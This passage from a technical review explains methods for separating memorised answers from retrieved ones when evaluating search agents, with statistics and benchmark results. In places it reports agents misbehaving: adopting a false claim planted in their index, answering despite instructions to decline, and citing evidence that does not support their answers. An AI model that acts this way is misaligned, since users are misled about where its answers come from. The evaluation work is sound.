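In a hypothetical test, an agent answers the same 100 parameter questions with a full index and with an empty one. The two accuracy figures alone don't show which questions it answered correctly in one condition but not the other.

| | Correct with empty index | Not correct with empty index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with full index | 58 | 20 | 78 |
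| Not correct with full index | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

The agent scores 78 per cent with the full index and 61 per cent with the empty one, a retrieval gain of 17 points. Of the 78 questions it answers correctly with the full index, it also answers 58 (74 per cent) correctly with the empty one. Dividing 61 by 78 would overstate this share at 78 per cent, because the 61 includes three questions that the agent got wrong with the full index.

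The agent did not need the index to answer 58 of the questions, although it may well have copied some of those answers from it. These 58 questions therefore can't be used to distinguish a good search tool from a useless one, but the result doesn't show that the agent ignores its documents.

The index seems to have done harm on the three questions in the bottom-left cell. This happens in practice. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, told two models to answer 100 factual questions from their own knowledge. GPT-4o got 74 right and Llama 3.1 8B got 49. When the models then received passages chosen to support the correct answer, they got 38 and 42 per cent of those questions wrong. An automatic search had picked the passages, so some were probably incomplete or off the point, and both models are old. Searching can also use up an agent's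 time or steps. Adhikari and colleagues traced three failures of one configuration of their agent to timeouts and exhausted step limits while the knowledge graph was on. Random variation between runs will also put some questions in this cell, and running the agent twice with the full index gives an idea of how many.

A statistical test can show whether the gain of 17 points might be due to chance. The exact McNemar test considers only the questions whose result changed, here 20 + 3 = 23, because the other 77 say nothing about which condition is better. If the index made no difference, each of the 23 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 3, in either direction, is

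p = 2 × [C(23,0) + C(23,1) + C(23,2) + C(23,3)] / 2²³ = 2 × (1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771) / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0005,

where C(23,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 23. Chance is a poor explanation for such a result. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 8 to 26 points, so the index clearly helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The p-value doesn't depend on how many questions the agent gets right in both conditions. If 8 questions were right both times and 69 wrong both times, the agent would score 28 with documents and 11 without. The gain would still be 17 points and p 0.0005, but the agent would get only 8 of those 28 questions (29 per cent) right without documents. An evaluator who reports only that retrieval "significantly improves accuracy" does not distinguish between these two agents.

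The test also assumes that the questions are independent. Results on twenty questions about the same manual may all change together if the agent fails to find that manual. Sethi and colleagues used the same test to compare prompts, but computed the uncertainty of their rates by resampling whole subject areas, because items within an area shared a template. A benchmark built from a handful of manuals similarly needs to account for the dependence between questions about the same manual.

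### Correct answers that nobody memorised

Some of the 61 correct answers from the empty-index run may be guesses rather than memorised values. Time steps in molecular dynamics are usually 1, 2 or 4 femtoseconds. If the correct value is one of these, an agent that picks among them at random will be right a third of the time. Adhikari and colleagues' results also show that an agent can score without memorisation. No model can have memorised the properties of the fictional materials in their study, yet the agent without the graph scored 0.34, perhaps because values typical of similar materials were sometimes close enough.

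A question can also contain part of its own answer. On LOONG level 2, Chen and colleagues found five questions that the full system answered correctly although the winning company appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. The model was very unlikely to have remembered the figures, since its closed-book score was 0.06. They attribute the correct answers to guessing among the few companies named in each question.

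Some answers may be derived rather than recalled. An agent with an empty index still has its calculator and perhaps a simulator. It can work out the time step for a cavity with 32 cells per side, or find an energy cutoff by a convergence test, and a benchmark of simulation skill should reward both. The closed-book test removes the tools, but the base model can still do short calculations.

Accuracy without documents is therefore an upper limit on what the agent recalled in that run, and how far it exceeds actual recall depends on the type of question. No agent can derive the default time step in GROMACS, so a correct answer must be recalled or guessed. A correct answer to the cavity question could be recalled, guessed or derived. Evaluators can estimate recall more closely by reporting the two types separately and by including some questions about invented software to measure how often plausible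 guesses succeed. The conclusion about search still holds, because the agent didn't get those 61 answers from the index.

### Choosing experimental conditions without data

The closest published equivalent of these tests for parameter choice is a pair of checks in *DASH* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Their system helps chemists find good reaction conditions, such as a catalyst and a temperature, in as few experiments as possible. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses that model to shortlist candidates, and has a language model choose the next experiment. *DASH* tests the system on four published datasets, where running an "experiment" means looking up a result in a table. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, might have seen those tables in training.

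In the first check, Zero Observation, the language model proposed and ranked 40 sets of conditions in a single reply, without seeing any results. In the second, Pure Reasoning, it proposed one set at a time and saw the result before choosing the next, but had no statistical model. If it had memorised the tables, it should have found nearly optimal conditions quickly in both checks. It stayed far below the best result in the data in the first check, and although it improved with feedback in the second, it still did worse than the full system.

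Zero Observation is in effect a closed-book test for settings, and Pure Reasoning adds feedback but no documents. Both checks are well suited to testing whether the model had memorised the best entries in these particular tables, which was the researchers' question, but less suited to detecting memorised default values. A chemist's usual conditions for a reaction are seldom the best of thousands of combinations, so a model could propose the standard choice every time and still finish far below the optimum. To detect that kind of recall, an evaluator would compare the model's first proposals with the most common conditions in the literature, and its results with those of random choices.

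Zhao and colleagues also tested all 22,317 records in the datasets for direct memorisation. In one test, the model had to pick the true result from among similar false ones, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly. In the other, it had to fill in a missing table entry. It recovered none of 8,804 rare values exactly, which is strong evidence against word-for-word memory of the tables. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. On three datasets the model was right only 13 to 14 per cent of the time, clearly below chance, so some bias must have affected its choices and could have masked a weak memory. On the fourth it scored 22.5 per cent (confidence interval 21.5 to 23.6), slightly above chance but below the 25 per cent threshold the researchers had set in advance for detectable memorisation.

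The researchers found no detectable evidence of memorisation, but noted that this doesn't rule out exposure during pretraining. Prior knowledge seemed to help their system. When they replaced the language model's suggested starting points with random ones and also switched off its record of past results, the average quality of the best conditions found fell by 7.4 per cent. Because they made both changes together, the model's knowledge from training could account for none, some or all of that loss.

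## Removing the answer while leaving search in place

Agents seldom search an empty index in normal use. Ordinary search software returns the closest passages it has, even when none of them answers the query, so an agent that misses the right document usually receives text about something similar. An evidence-blocked test reproduces this situation by removing the documents that support the correct answer and leaving the rest of the index searchable.

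Suppose a question asks for the time step of an all-atom simulation, and the evaluator has removed every page that gives it. The agent may find a page on MARTINI, a force field that represents groups of atoms as single particles, and answer 20 femtoseconds. Or it may ignore that page and give the 2 femtoseconds it remembers. A test with an empty search index can't show which the agent would do, because the search returns no misleading page.

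### Finding everything that supports the answer

The evaluator has to know which documents to remove. *BrowseComp-Plus* identifies them for 830 difficult web-research questions, using a collection of 100,195 documents. OpenAI's o3 model searched the web for pages that supported each known answer, and 14 student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, which support steps towards the answer, and 2.9 gold documents, which contain the answer. A gold document need not state the answer explicitly. For example, if the answer is that someone published seven papers, a list of those papers qualifies. The collection also has about 76 "hard negatives" per question, which are pages that look relevant but don't support the answer.

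GPT-4.1 answered 93.49 per cent of the questions when it received all the supporting documents, so the labelled documents are nearly always sufficient, but other documents may be sufficient too. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) searched with the question, the answer and the removed passage until no remaining result contained the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues removed any passage that contained the answer's wording, then confirmed that none of the 266,969 passages their agents received contained it.

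Matching the wording works as badly for numbers here as it does in searches of training data, and it would also miss a page that gives 0.005 seconds as 5 milliseconds. The evaluator must decide whether information that only helps an agent derive the answer counts as support. If the page that prints 520 electronvolts for magnesium oxide is gone, an agent can still multiply oxygen's ENMAX by 1.3. A test of recall should remove the ENMAX value and the multiplier too, while a test of derivation should keep them.

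*DeclineCraft* (2026) avoids deleting answers by indexing game wiki pages as they stood on a certain day and drawing its unanswerable questions from pages created later. It also checks whether the models can answer these questions without retrieval. An evaluator could similarly index the manual for one release of a simulator and ask about settings introduced in the next. If the later release is newer than the model's training data, the agent has nothing to recall, so the test would show how often it invents a setting or guesses the right one.

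### Irrelevant passages compared with refused searches

Chandradevan and colleagues ran an evidence-blocked test on the same questions, in which they made the search tool refuse every query. The table gives their results for the 257 items from Natural Questions. "Wrong" includes a few hedged answers.

| Agent's base model | Correct, irrelevant passages (%) | Correct, every search refused (%) | Wrong, irrelevant passages (%) | Wrong, every search refused (%) |
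|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5.8 | 0.0 | 69.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.8 | 17.1 | 50.6 | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.0 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6 | 46.3 | 52.9 | 46.3 |

Qwen3-32B got 5.8 per cent of answers right when the tool returned irrelevant passages but none when it refused, so the refusals had hidden a little recall. They had also prevented many errors. Across all the agents, 65 per cent of the wrong answers given after irrelevant passages copied words from one of those passages. Opus 5.5, by contrast, scored almost 5 points lower with irrelevant passages than with refusals.

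### Closed-book and blocked search on BrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a much larger loss. It examines whether search agents discover answers or mainly use the web to confirm what they already remember. The researchers first tested six models without tools on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH (its Chinese counterpart), GAIA (general assistant tasks), and Humanity's Last Exam.

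They measured pass@4, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of four independent attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, then

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

With p = 0.2, pass@4 is 59 per cent. Pass@4 is therefore a generous measure of what a model can produce. It is risky for parameter questions with few plausible answers, because an agent that guesses among three equally likely time steps has a pass@4 of 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 80 per cent.

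Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, closed-book pass@4 ranged from 20.4 to 62.0 per cent, with a mean of 38.9. High scores on Humanity's Last Exam are unsurprising, since it tests expert knowledge and reasoning. The BrowseComp results matter more because its questions are supposed to require persistent browsing. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 per cent without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 per cent and gained 49.4 points. Their scores with tools were about 3 points apart, although search contributed far more to DeepSeek's. Since 44.5 per cent is a pass@4 figure, MiniMax's average accuracy on a single closed-book attempt could be anywhere from 11.1 to 44.5 per cent.

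The evidence-blocked test used an index of the *BrowseComp-Plus* collection that left out all the evidence and gold documents. The agents could search normally, but found only irrelevant pages and hard negatives.

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 (%) | Evidence-blocked pass@4 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | −36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | −23.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | −13.9 |
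| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | −15.5 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | −13.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | −16.9 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 | −19.9 |

Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't help than with no tool at all. The researchers attribute this to what they call intrinsic knowledge dependence, in which an agent guesses from memory, searches for confirmation, and gets confused when it finds none. They argue that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when the search turns up nothing useful.

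### Instructions and unsupported answers

The two conditions also had different instructions. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a candidate that fitted most of the clues and, if uncertain, to make their "best educated guess". The default search prompt told them to cross-check information from credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that reached its limit of steps or text had to answer from the information it had gathered. Some of the fall may therefore come from agents following instructions, but pass@4 can't be used to measure how much, because it scores a withheld answer the same as a wrong one.

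It is also debatable whether an agent should keep an answer that its documents don't support. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) take the view that it should not. They tested three commercial retrieval systems on 1,000 factual questions, including 18 "canaries" that had no answer in the documents. They counted any answer to a canary as a violation, even a correct one, because it could only have come from the model's memory.

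The three systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, at 97.0 to 98.0 per cent, but differed widely in how often they answered the canaries. Each system received the 18 canary questions three times. Google's answered in 53 of the 54 trials and was right in 33, although its instructions told it to rely on the documents and explained how to decline. OpenAI's answered in 12 trials and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. The rates are imprecise because there were only 18 questions, and all three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose system answered the fewest canaries. The result for Google's system still agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that such an instruction doesn't reliably prevent recall.

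Training can change this behaviour quickly. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to search, and rewarded it only for answers that matched the key. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on questions whose evidence had been deleted fell from 47 per cent to between 3 and 14 per cent, depending on the run. This kind of training favours guessing because it never rewards abstention.

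As with contamination, whether an unsupported "2 femtoseconds" counts as a failure on a parameter question depends on the ability the evaluator claims to measure.

### Why filler documents are not neutral

The remaining documents can also affect the score. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, re-examined an earlier finding that adding random documents to a prompt can improve a model's answers. They gave models a question, the document containing the answer, and a varying number of other documents.

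The first experiment repeated the original, with the same old models and limit of 15 tokens per answer. Llama 2 answered 56 per cent of the questions correctly when it received only the document containing the answer. Adding one related document that lacked the answer reduced this to 43 per cent, and adding ten reduced it to 37. Random documents had a less regular effect. Adding one lowered accuracy to 49 per cent, while adding 14 raised it to 59.

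The apparent benefit of random text came largely from the test's design. Many answers reached the 15-token limit, and some models replied that there was no answer when there was one. Given only the right document, Llama 3 often produced blank placeholders and scored 15 per cent. Adding 12 random documents raised its accuracy to 69 per cent. Mazuryk and colleagues then used a clearer instruction, each model's own prompt format and a limit of 100 tokens. With these changes, adding 14 random documents lowered the accuracy of five models by 0.2 to 2.6 points. They didn't repeat the tests with related documents under the new conditions, so the drop from 56 to 43 per cent may also be partly an artefact of the design.

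These experiments differ from an evidence-blocked test because the prompts contained the right document and the models didn't search for themselves. But the results show that the type of filler matters, and that its measured effect can depend on something as minor as the length limit.

Repetition makes filler more harmful. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to an index that still held the true source. This overturned 58 to 73 per cent of the answers that their agents had previously got right. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching early. In a closer analysis of three agents with eight copies in the index, only 20 to 31 per cent of runs reached the true source. The agents adopted the false claim in 25 to 34 per cent of the runs that reached it and 70 to 85 per cent of those that did not.

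Software documentation often gives a popular default in dozens of tutorials and the exception on a single page. If the correct answer is the exception, removing that page leaves an index with many documents that give the wrong value. If the correct answer is the default, the evaluator has to remove every tutorial that contains it. In both cases, the evaluator should report which value the remaining documents give. Running the test once with related filler and once with random filler would show how much the choice of filler affects the results.

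### Running the controls together

Fruitless searching, as well as refusals, may cause an empty-index score to understate recall. The loss in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that it can make an agent give up a correct answer that its base model remembers. MiniMax's 8.0 per cent, taken as a measure of its memory, would miss most of what the closed-book test revealed. The comparison is indirect, because an empty index has no hard negatives to mislead the agent.

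An evaluator should therefore run both closed-book and search-based controls. The next table uses invented numbers to show how one might interpret different results on the same 100 parameter questions. The closed-book prompt asks for a best guess.

| Closed-book | Empty index | Evidence-blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 20 | The remaining documents draw the agent away from answers it remembers |
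| 50 | 15 | 18 | The instructions or the failed searches make the agent withhold or abandon its answers |
| 15 | 45 | 43 | The agent works out settings with its calculator or simulator |
| 15 | 14 | 40 | Some of the remaining documents still reveal the answers |
| 15 | 14 | 12 | Most of the questions need the removed documents |

The choice of control also changes the retrieval gain. If the agent in the first row scores 78 with the full index, its gain is 28 points over the closed-book test, 30 over the empty index and 58 over the evidence-blocked test. The 58-point gain includes the points lost to the filler, so it would overstate what the documents contribute.

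### Questions about the last 90 days

Evaluators can also avoid recall by asking about facts too recent for a model to have learned. The *LiveBrowseComp* paper, which also reported the blocked-search experiment, introduced a benchmark of 335 such questions. Each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The questions draw on six regularly updated sources, including news, film, sports, earthquake and software-vulnerability records, and exclude famous events. Reviewers discarded a question if older pages could replace all the recent evidence, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

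Without search, all the models scored below 2 per cent on the new questions. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0 and 43.2 per cent over four attempts, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 per cent on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores in its table show drops of 14 to 36 points, with a mean of 29. People found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 30 per cent of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31 per cent of the new ones. The loss of useful memorised information therefore probably explains much of the drop, though recent, obscure pages may be harder for an agent's search tool to find than for a person.

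The order of the models changed too. GLM 5.1 fell from fourth place to seventh, while DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth. The reported rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.92 between BrowseComp and the new benchmark, so the experiment is better evidence that memory inflates scores than that it changes rankings.

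Fresh questions only partly suit parameter benchmarks. New releases bring new settings, but the time step for a standard simulation doesn't change every 90 days. A benchmark restricted to new settings would leave out most of what engineers ask.

### Tracing queries to their source

The record of a run can show whether an agent's search queries came from the model or from retrieved text. In a third experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each query to its first appearance, and classed the query as model-originated if that information appeared in the model's own reasoning before any retrieved text contained it. More than half of all queries were model-originated for every model, and the share passed 60 per cent in later rounds. For example, an agent that searches for "GROMACS 2 fs rigid bonds" before any passage has mentioned 2 femtoseconds is probably checking a value recalled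 from training. Chandradevan and colleagues also noticed that Claude models often searched for the answer they already suspected.

An agent that searches for a value it came up with itself may not have recalled that value from training. It might have derived the 2 femtoseconds from the bond vibrations and then searched to test that hypothesis, as a good researcher would.

When a search returned supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 24.7 to 32.2 per cent of the time, depending on the model. These figures probably understate how often the agents used the evidence, because an agent may use a passage later or without mentioning it.

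### Tracing answers to evidence

An agent can answer questions correctly without having gathered any evidence. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to move through several rooms and then answer questions about what it had seen. It never reached its target in 200 episodes, yet it answered 45.5 per cent of the 800 questions correctly, within 0.1 percentage points of the same model's score without images. When the researchers showed the model what it would have seen on the correct route, its accuracy rose to 57.4 per cent.

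*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) required an agent to support each answer from its own experience. The agent plays *Outer Wilds*, a game in which a small solar system resets about every 22 minutes and only the player's knowledge carries over. After each of eight loops, the agent received the same 164 questions about the game's world. For each question, it had to cite up to three stretches of its recorded play, with its position at the time, or say that it lacked evidence. A program checked that the recordings and positions matched. Two language models then judged whether each answer was correct and whether the cited images supported it.

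After the eighth loop, the agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol answered 44 of 48 questions correctly. Two judges checked whether the agent's own evidence supported those 44 answers, and one accepted 26 while the other accepted 30. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have credited the agent with learning all 44 facts by exploring. The gap was widest for questions about time, which are the closest equivalent to questions about numerical settings. The agent answered three of these six questions correctly, but the stricter judge accepted the evidence for none of them.

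Recall could explain some of the 14 to 18 unsupported answers, since the questions came from a public wiki and the model may have learned about the game in training. Others could be due to poor citation, since an agent might have seen the evidence but cited the wrong moment, or cited images that showed an object without naming it. The figures come from a single run, and nobody compared the judges with human judges. Yu and Tian also point out that supporting evidence doesn't prove the agent based its answer on it.

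Their scoring rule gives +1 for a correct and supported answer, −1 for a correct but unsupported one, and 0 for a wrong answer or none. Under the stricter judge, the final score was 100 × (26 − 18) / 164 = 4.9, down from 7.3 after the first loop, even though correct answers had risen from 24 to 44. The rule exposes unsupported answers, but it also scores a correct answer with a bad citation below a wrong answer. A parameter benchmark could avoid that by reporting accuracy and support separately.

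A citation alone does not show that an agent found evidence for its answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* required agents to cite their sources, and Qwen3-32B did so for about 90 per cent of questions when it used the strongest search software. But only 20 per cent of its citations pointed to documents labelled as evidence for the question, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-5.

For a parameter question, an evaluator should check that the agent retrieved the cited passage, that the passage states or implies the value, and that it applies to the case. A page giving 0.005 seconds for a cavity with 20 cells per side does not support the same value for a cavity with 32. To test whether the answer depended on the passage, the evaluator can remove it, along with any others that give the value, and run the agent again. If the answer stays the same, the agent didn't need the passage it cited.

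## Changing the problem so that the remembered value is wrong

An altered-value test can show whether an agent recalled an answer or derived it, whereas removing documents shows only which answers the agent can give without them. The evaluator changes the problem so that its correct answer differs from the value a model would remember, then compares the agent's answers to both versions. If the agent gives the same answer to both, it was probably recalling. If it gives the new correct value, it must have taken the change into account.

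### What a useful variant needs

The old value has to count as wrong under the benchmark's own scoring rule. If d is the default, r the new correct value and t the tolerance, that means

|d − r| > t × |r|.

A small change can easily leave the remembered value within tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the cavity's remembered time step would still pass on any grid from 18 to 22 cells per side, so an evaluator who changed the grid from 20 cells to 21 would still credit recall.

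The change also mustn't make the problem harder. If the new version needs a longer calculation or a more obscure fact, accuracy may fall even for an agent that never relied on memory. An evaluator can check whether the two versions are equally hard by giving both to people, or to a model that has all the necessary facts in its prompt.

The evaluator should record the wrong answers as well as count them. Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly. On the altered versions of those 80, it gives the new value 48 times, the old value 25 times and some other number 7 times. 32 of its answers are now wrong, but only the 25 that repeat the old value suggest recall. The other seven could be arithmetic errors. Some of the 25 may also be guesses if the questions have only a few plausible answers.

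Evaluators can change the question, the documents or the results of experiments, and their choice determines which ability they test. If they change the grid in the question, the agent has to derive the answer. The default time step in GROMACS doesn't depend on anything in the question, so they would have to change the manual instead, and a correct answer would then show that the agent uses what it retrieves.

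### How SeedRG rewrites a question

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the measures of accuracy with and without documents, also developed SeedRG, a program that automatically alters existing questions. It starts from "seed" questions, each with a supporting text, from the benchmarks HotpotQA, WikiHop (whose questions also combine facts from several documents) and QASC (multiple-choice science questions). The program then works in five steps.

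1. It extracts a reasoning graph from the question and the text. The points of the graph are people, places and other entities, and the links are the relations between them. For a question about the nationality of a band's lead singer, one link runs from the band to the singer and another from the singer to the nationality.
2. For each entity, a language model proposes a replacement of the same type that models are unlikely to know. In one example, the Hurlingham Reggae Band became Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer changed from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh".
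3. The program makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the text.
4. It extracts the graphs again and discards the new question if their structure no longer matches the original.
5. It puts the new question to a model three times without the text. If any reply contains the correct answer, it discards the question and tries other replacements.

GPT-4o-mini generated the new questions, and Liu and colleagues tested three stronger models on them. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without any documents.

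| Model | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, new | WikiHop, original | WikiHop, new | QASC, original | QASC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 62.9 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 82.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 4.1 | 40.0 | 5.7 | 77.0 | 16.0 |

The new QASC scores are close to the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight options. Liu and colleagues report an overall reduction of at least 78 per cent, but Claude's scores fell by only 71 per cent on HotpotQA and 67 per cent on WikiHop. The check in the fifth step can catch only questions that the model running it can answer, so a stronger model may still know or guess some of the remaining answers.

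Asking a language model for new questions worked less well. Liu and colleagues told one to use entirely different entities and facts and to make the answer depend on the supplied text, but GPT-5 still answered 19 to 39 per cent of these questions without the text. One question asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*. The text for another named an invented guitarist for a band called The Echoes, but the tested model gave the guitarist of a real band with that name. An evaluator who asks a model to make up "unfamiliar" simulation settings should expect similar failures and test every question.

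### Whether the new questions are harder

GPT-5 answered 83.8 per cent of the original HotpotQA questions when it had the supporting documents, but only 43.2 per cent of the new ones. The loss of useful memories explains some of this fall, but not all of it. GPT-5 could answer half of the original questions without documents. Even if it got every one of those right again, it must have answered at least

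(83.8 − 50.0) / 50.0 = 68 per cent

of the others with the help of the text, which is well above 43 per cent. The same calculation gives a smaller discrepancy for Claude and a similar one for Gemini. The new questions therefore seem to be harder, or some of the rewritten texts no longer support the answer clearly. Liu and colleagues did find that accuracy fell when they kept the entities and rewired the links between them, so the structure of the graph matters. But two questions with the same graph can still differ in difficulty.

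Changing the names in a question probably does not in itself lower scores. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) has two versions of a collection of more than 6,000 documents, identical except that one uses real names and the other uses invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Models were tested on 1,200 questions in both versions. Without documents, they scored about 20 out of 100 on the real names and close to zero on the invented ones. When the prompt included the right documents among some irrelevant ones, they did as well or better on the invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had no memories to distract them from the text.

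The retrieval software found fewer of the necessary documents in the renamed collection, possibly because it indexed the documents with GPT-5 mini, which had learned the real names in training. GPT-5 mini's advantage on real names grew by 4.0 points when it searched once before each answer, but shrank by 5.2 points when it alternated between searching and reasoning. A comparison of retrieval methods on renamed documents therefore partly measures how well each method handles unfamiliar names, which may be the right thing to measure for a firm with an in-house solver.

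### Four retrieval methods on the old and new questions

Liu and colleagues used SeedRG to compare four retrieval methods. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy with each, in per cent.

| Method | How it organises documents | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, new | WikiHop, original | WikiHop, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | A graph of facts that serves as a memory index | 86.5 | 47.3 | 90.0 | 55.7 |
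| SemanticRAG | A ranking by similarity of meaning | 83.8 | 44.6 | 87.1 | 51.4 |
| GraphRAG | A graph of the whole collection | 85.1 | 36.5 | 71.4 | 47.1 |
| OGRAG | Categories and relations defined by experts | 85.1 | 29.7 | 85.7 | 45.7 |
| Gap between best and worst | | 2.7 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 10.0 |

On the original HotpotQA questions, the best and worst methods were only two correct answers apart out of 74. On the new questions, HippoRAG answered 35 correctly and OGRAG only 22. GPT-5 could answer half of the original questions from memory, which apparently hid how much worse the weaker methods were.

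WikiHop doesn't fit this account. The methods already differed by 18.6 points on the original questions, and the gap narrowed on the new ones, as it did with Claude and Gemini. Liu and colleagues also present HippoRAG's lead over OGRAG and GraphRAG as hidden by the original benchmarks. But in their full results, HippoRAG beat both methods on the original HotpotQA and WikiHop questions with all three models, though sometimes narrowly. With GPT-5, its lead over plain SemanticRAG on HotpotQA was two questions both before and after the change.

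The samples are also small. Treating the two methods' results as independent gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 33 points for the 17.6-point gap. Liu and colleagues regenerated the WikiHop questions four times and found that the scores stayed stable, so the particular replacement names probably matter little. The HotpotQA result is reasonable evidence that recall can hide a large difference between retrieval methods, but not that it usually does.

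### Changing what the experiments show

An agent that can run experiments can find a value without recalling it, so an evaluator can alter what the experiments reveal. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tests agents on 52 tasks based mostly on the records of real laboratories. The agent receives the notebooks, data and interim conclusions that the laboratory had at a certain point, then requests experiments within a budget. A second agent returns readings taken from the full records or calculated with programs fitted to them. A judge model then compares the tested agent's report with what the laboratory later found. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100.

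The records are public, so a model might remember the study's conclusion. To test for this, Wan and Zhu kept the handoff word for word but changed the true state of the laboratory and the program that calculates the readings. An agent that relied on the published study would then report the original conclusion. They prepared 11 such states and confirmed that an expert's sequence of experiments still solved each task. They excluded one state because the agent never ran an experiment that involved the changed part. In 8 of the other 10, the agent's conclusion followed the new state. In one, the agent got only the direction of the change right, and in another, it reached a conclusion consistent with the new state but had not verified it. No run mentioned the original study.

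The design has a clear advantage over most altered-value tests, because nothing in the text can alert the agent to the change. But the agent had little to remember. Wan and Zhu asked Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, to name the study behind each of the 52 tasks and say what it remembered about the study. In a separate call, they asked for the most likely answer. The model named the source of 9 tasks, remembered the conclusion of none, and worked out the answer to 2. Fable 5.2 named 16 sources and remembered one conclusion.

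Recognising the source didn't help either model. Opus 5.5 scored 43.3 on the tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on the 22 it didn't recognise. Fable 5.2 scored 49.0 on the tasks whose source it named and 58.7 on the rest. The altered states therefore show that an agent follows its readings when its memory is weak, but it would be much more inclined to use a remembered value if that value were a famous default.

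Wan and Zhu also removed the experiments by setting the budget to zero on the 33 tasks whose handoff lacks the decisive data. Neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any of them. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed 6 of the same tasks, and 28 could be passed by at least one of the tested agents. The scoring may explain part of this result, because many criteria require evidence that the agent obtained during the run, and an agent that misses any core criterion scores zero. An agent could therefore have remembered the right answer and still failed, so the closed-book questions are the better guide to what the models remembered.

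Memory was much stronger in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 118 research problems with published formulas and built a simulator for each that follows a modified formula. For earthquakes, for example, they added a term for the energy that seismic waves lose with distance. Agents chose inputs, received noisy outputs and tried to find the modified formula. The researchers had separately asked each model to write the published formula given only a list of its variables. All 14 models could do this for 11 of the problems, and none could for 46.

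| | 11 problems that every model recalled | 46 problems that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recovers at least the published formula | 92% | 61% |
| Agent recovers the full modified formula | 12–13% | 12–13% |

On the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a substance absorbs to its concentration, all 14 models recovered the published formula and none found the modified one. Huang and colleagues give the published formula half marks. A grader that accepted it as correct would have given every model full marks for something it could have recalled. The agents found the modifications about as often in problems with familiar formulas as in the others, which counts against the idea that memory prevents discovery.

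### Cheaper variants

Changing a number in a document takes much less work than building a simulated laboratory. In *PRGB Benchmark*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) replace the answer in each supporting document with a placeholder, then fill it with different values of the same type, such as various dates if the answer is a date. The benchmark has 3,887 questions in English and 3,387 in Chinese. Each question's score is the average over the values tried, three in the main experiments. A model that always gives the remembered answer therefore scores zero, unless that answer is among the three.

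Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.9 per cent on the English questions and GPT-4o scored 60.9 per cent. In a test of the Qwen2.5 models, about 30 per cent of the questions were answered correctly with some values and incorrectly with others, so testing those questions with a single altered value would have been unreliable. Some errors come from the distracting documents in the prompts rather than from recall. GPT-4o once answered a question about a performance by Mozart with the date of another person's performance. To isolate recall, an evaluator would have to count how often a model gives the real-world value instead of the one in the document.

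This method would suit software defaults. A short program could produce ten copies of a manual page, each with a different default time step. It would also have to change every other page that mentions the value and every calculation that uses it. Tan and colleagues had people check the questions that several models failed, about 30 per cent of the total, partly to make sure the new values didn't contradict the surrounding text.

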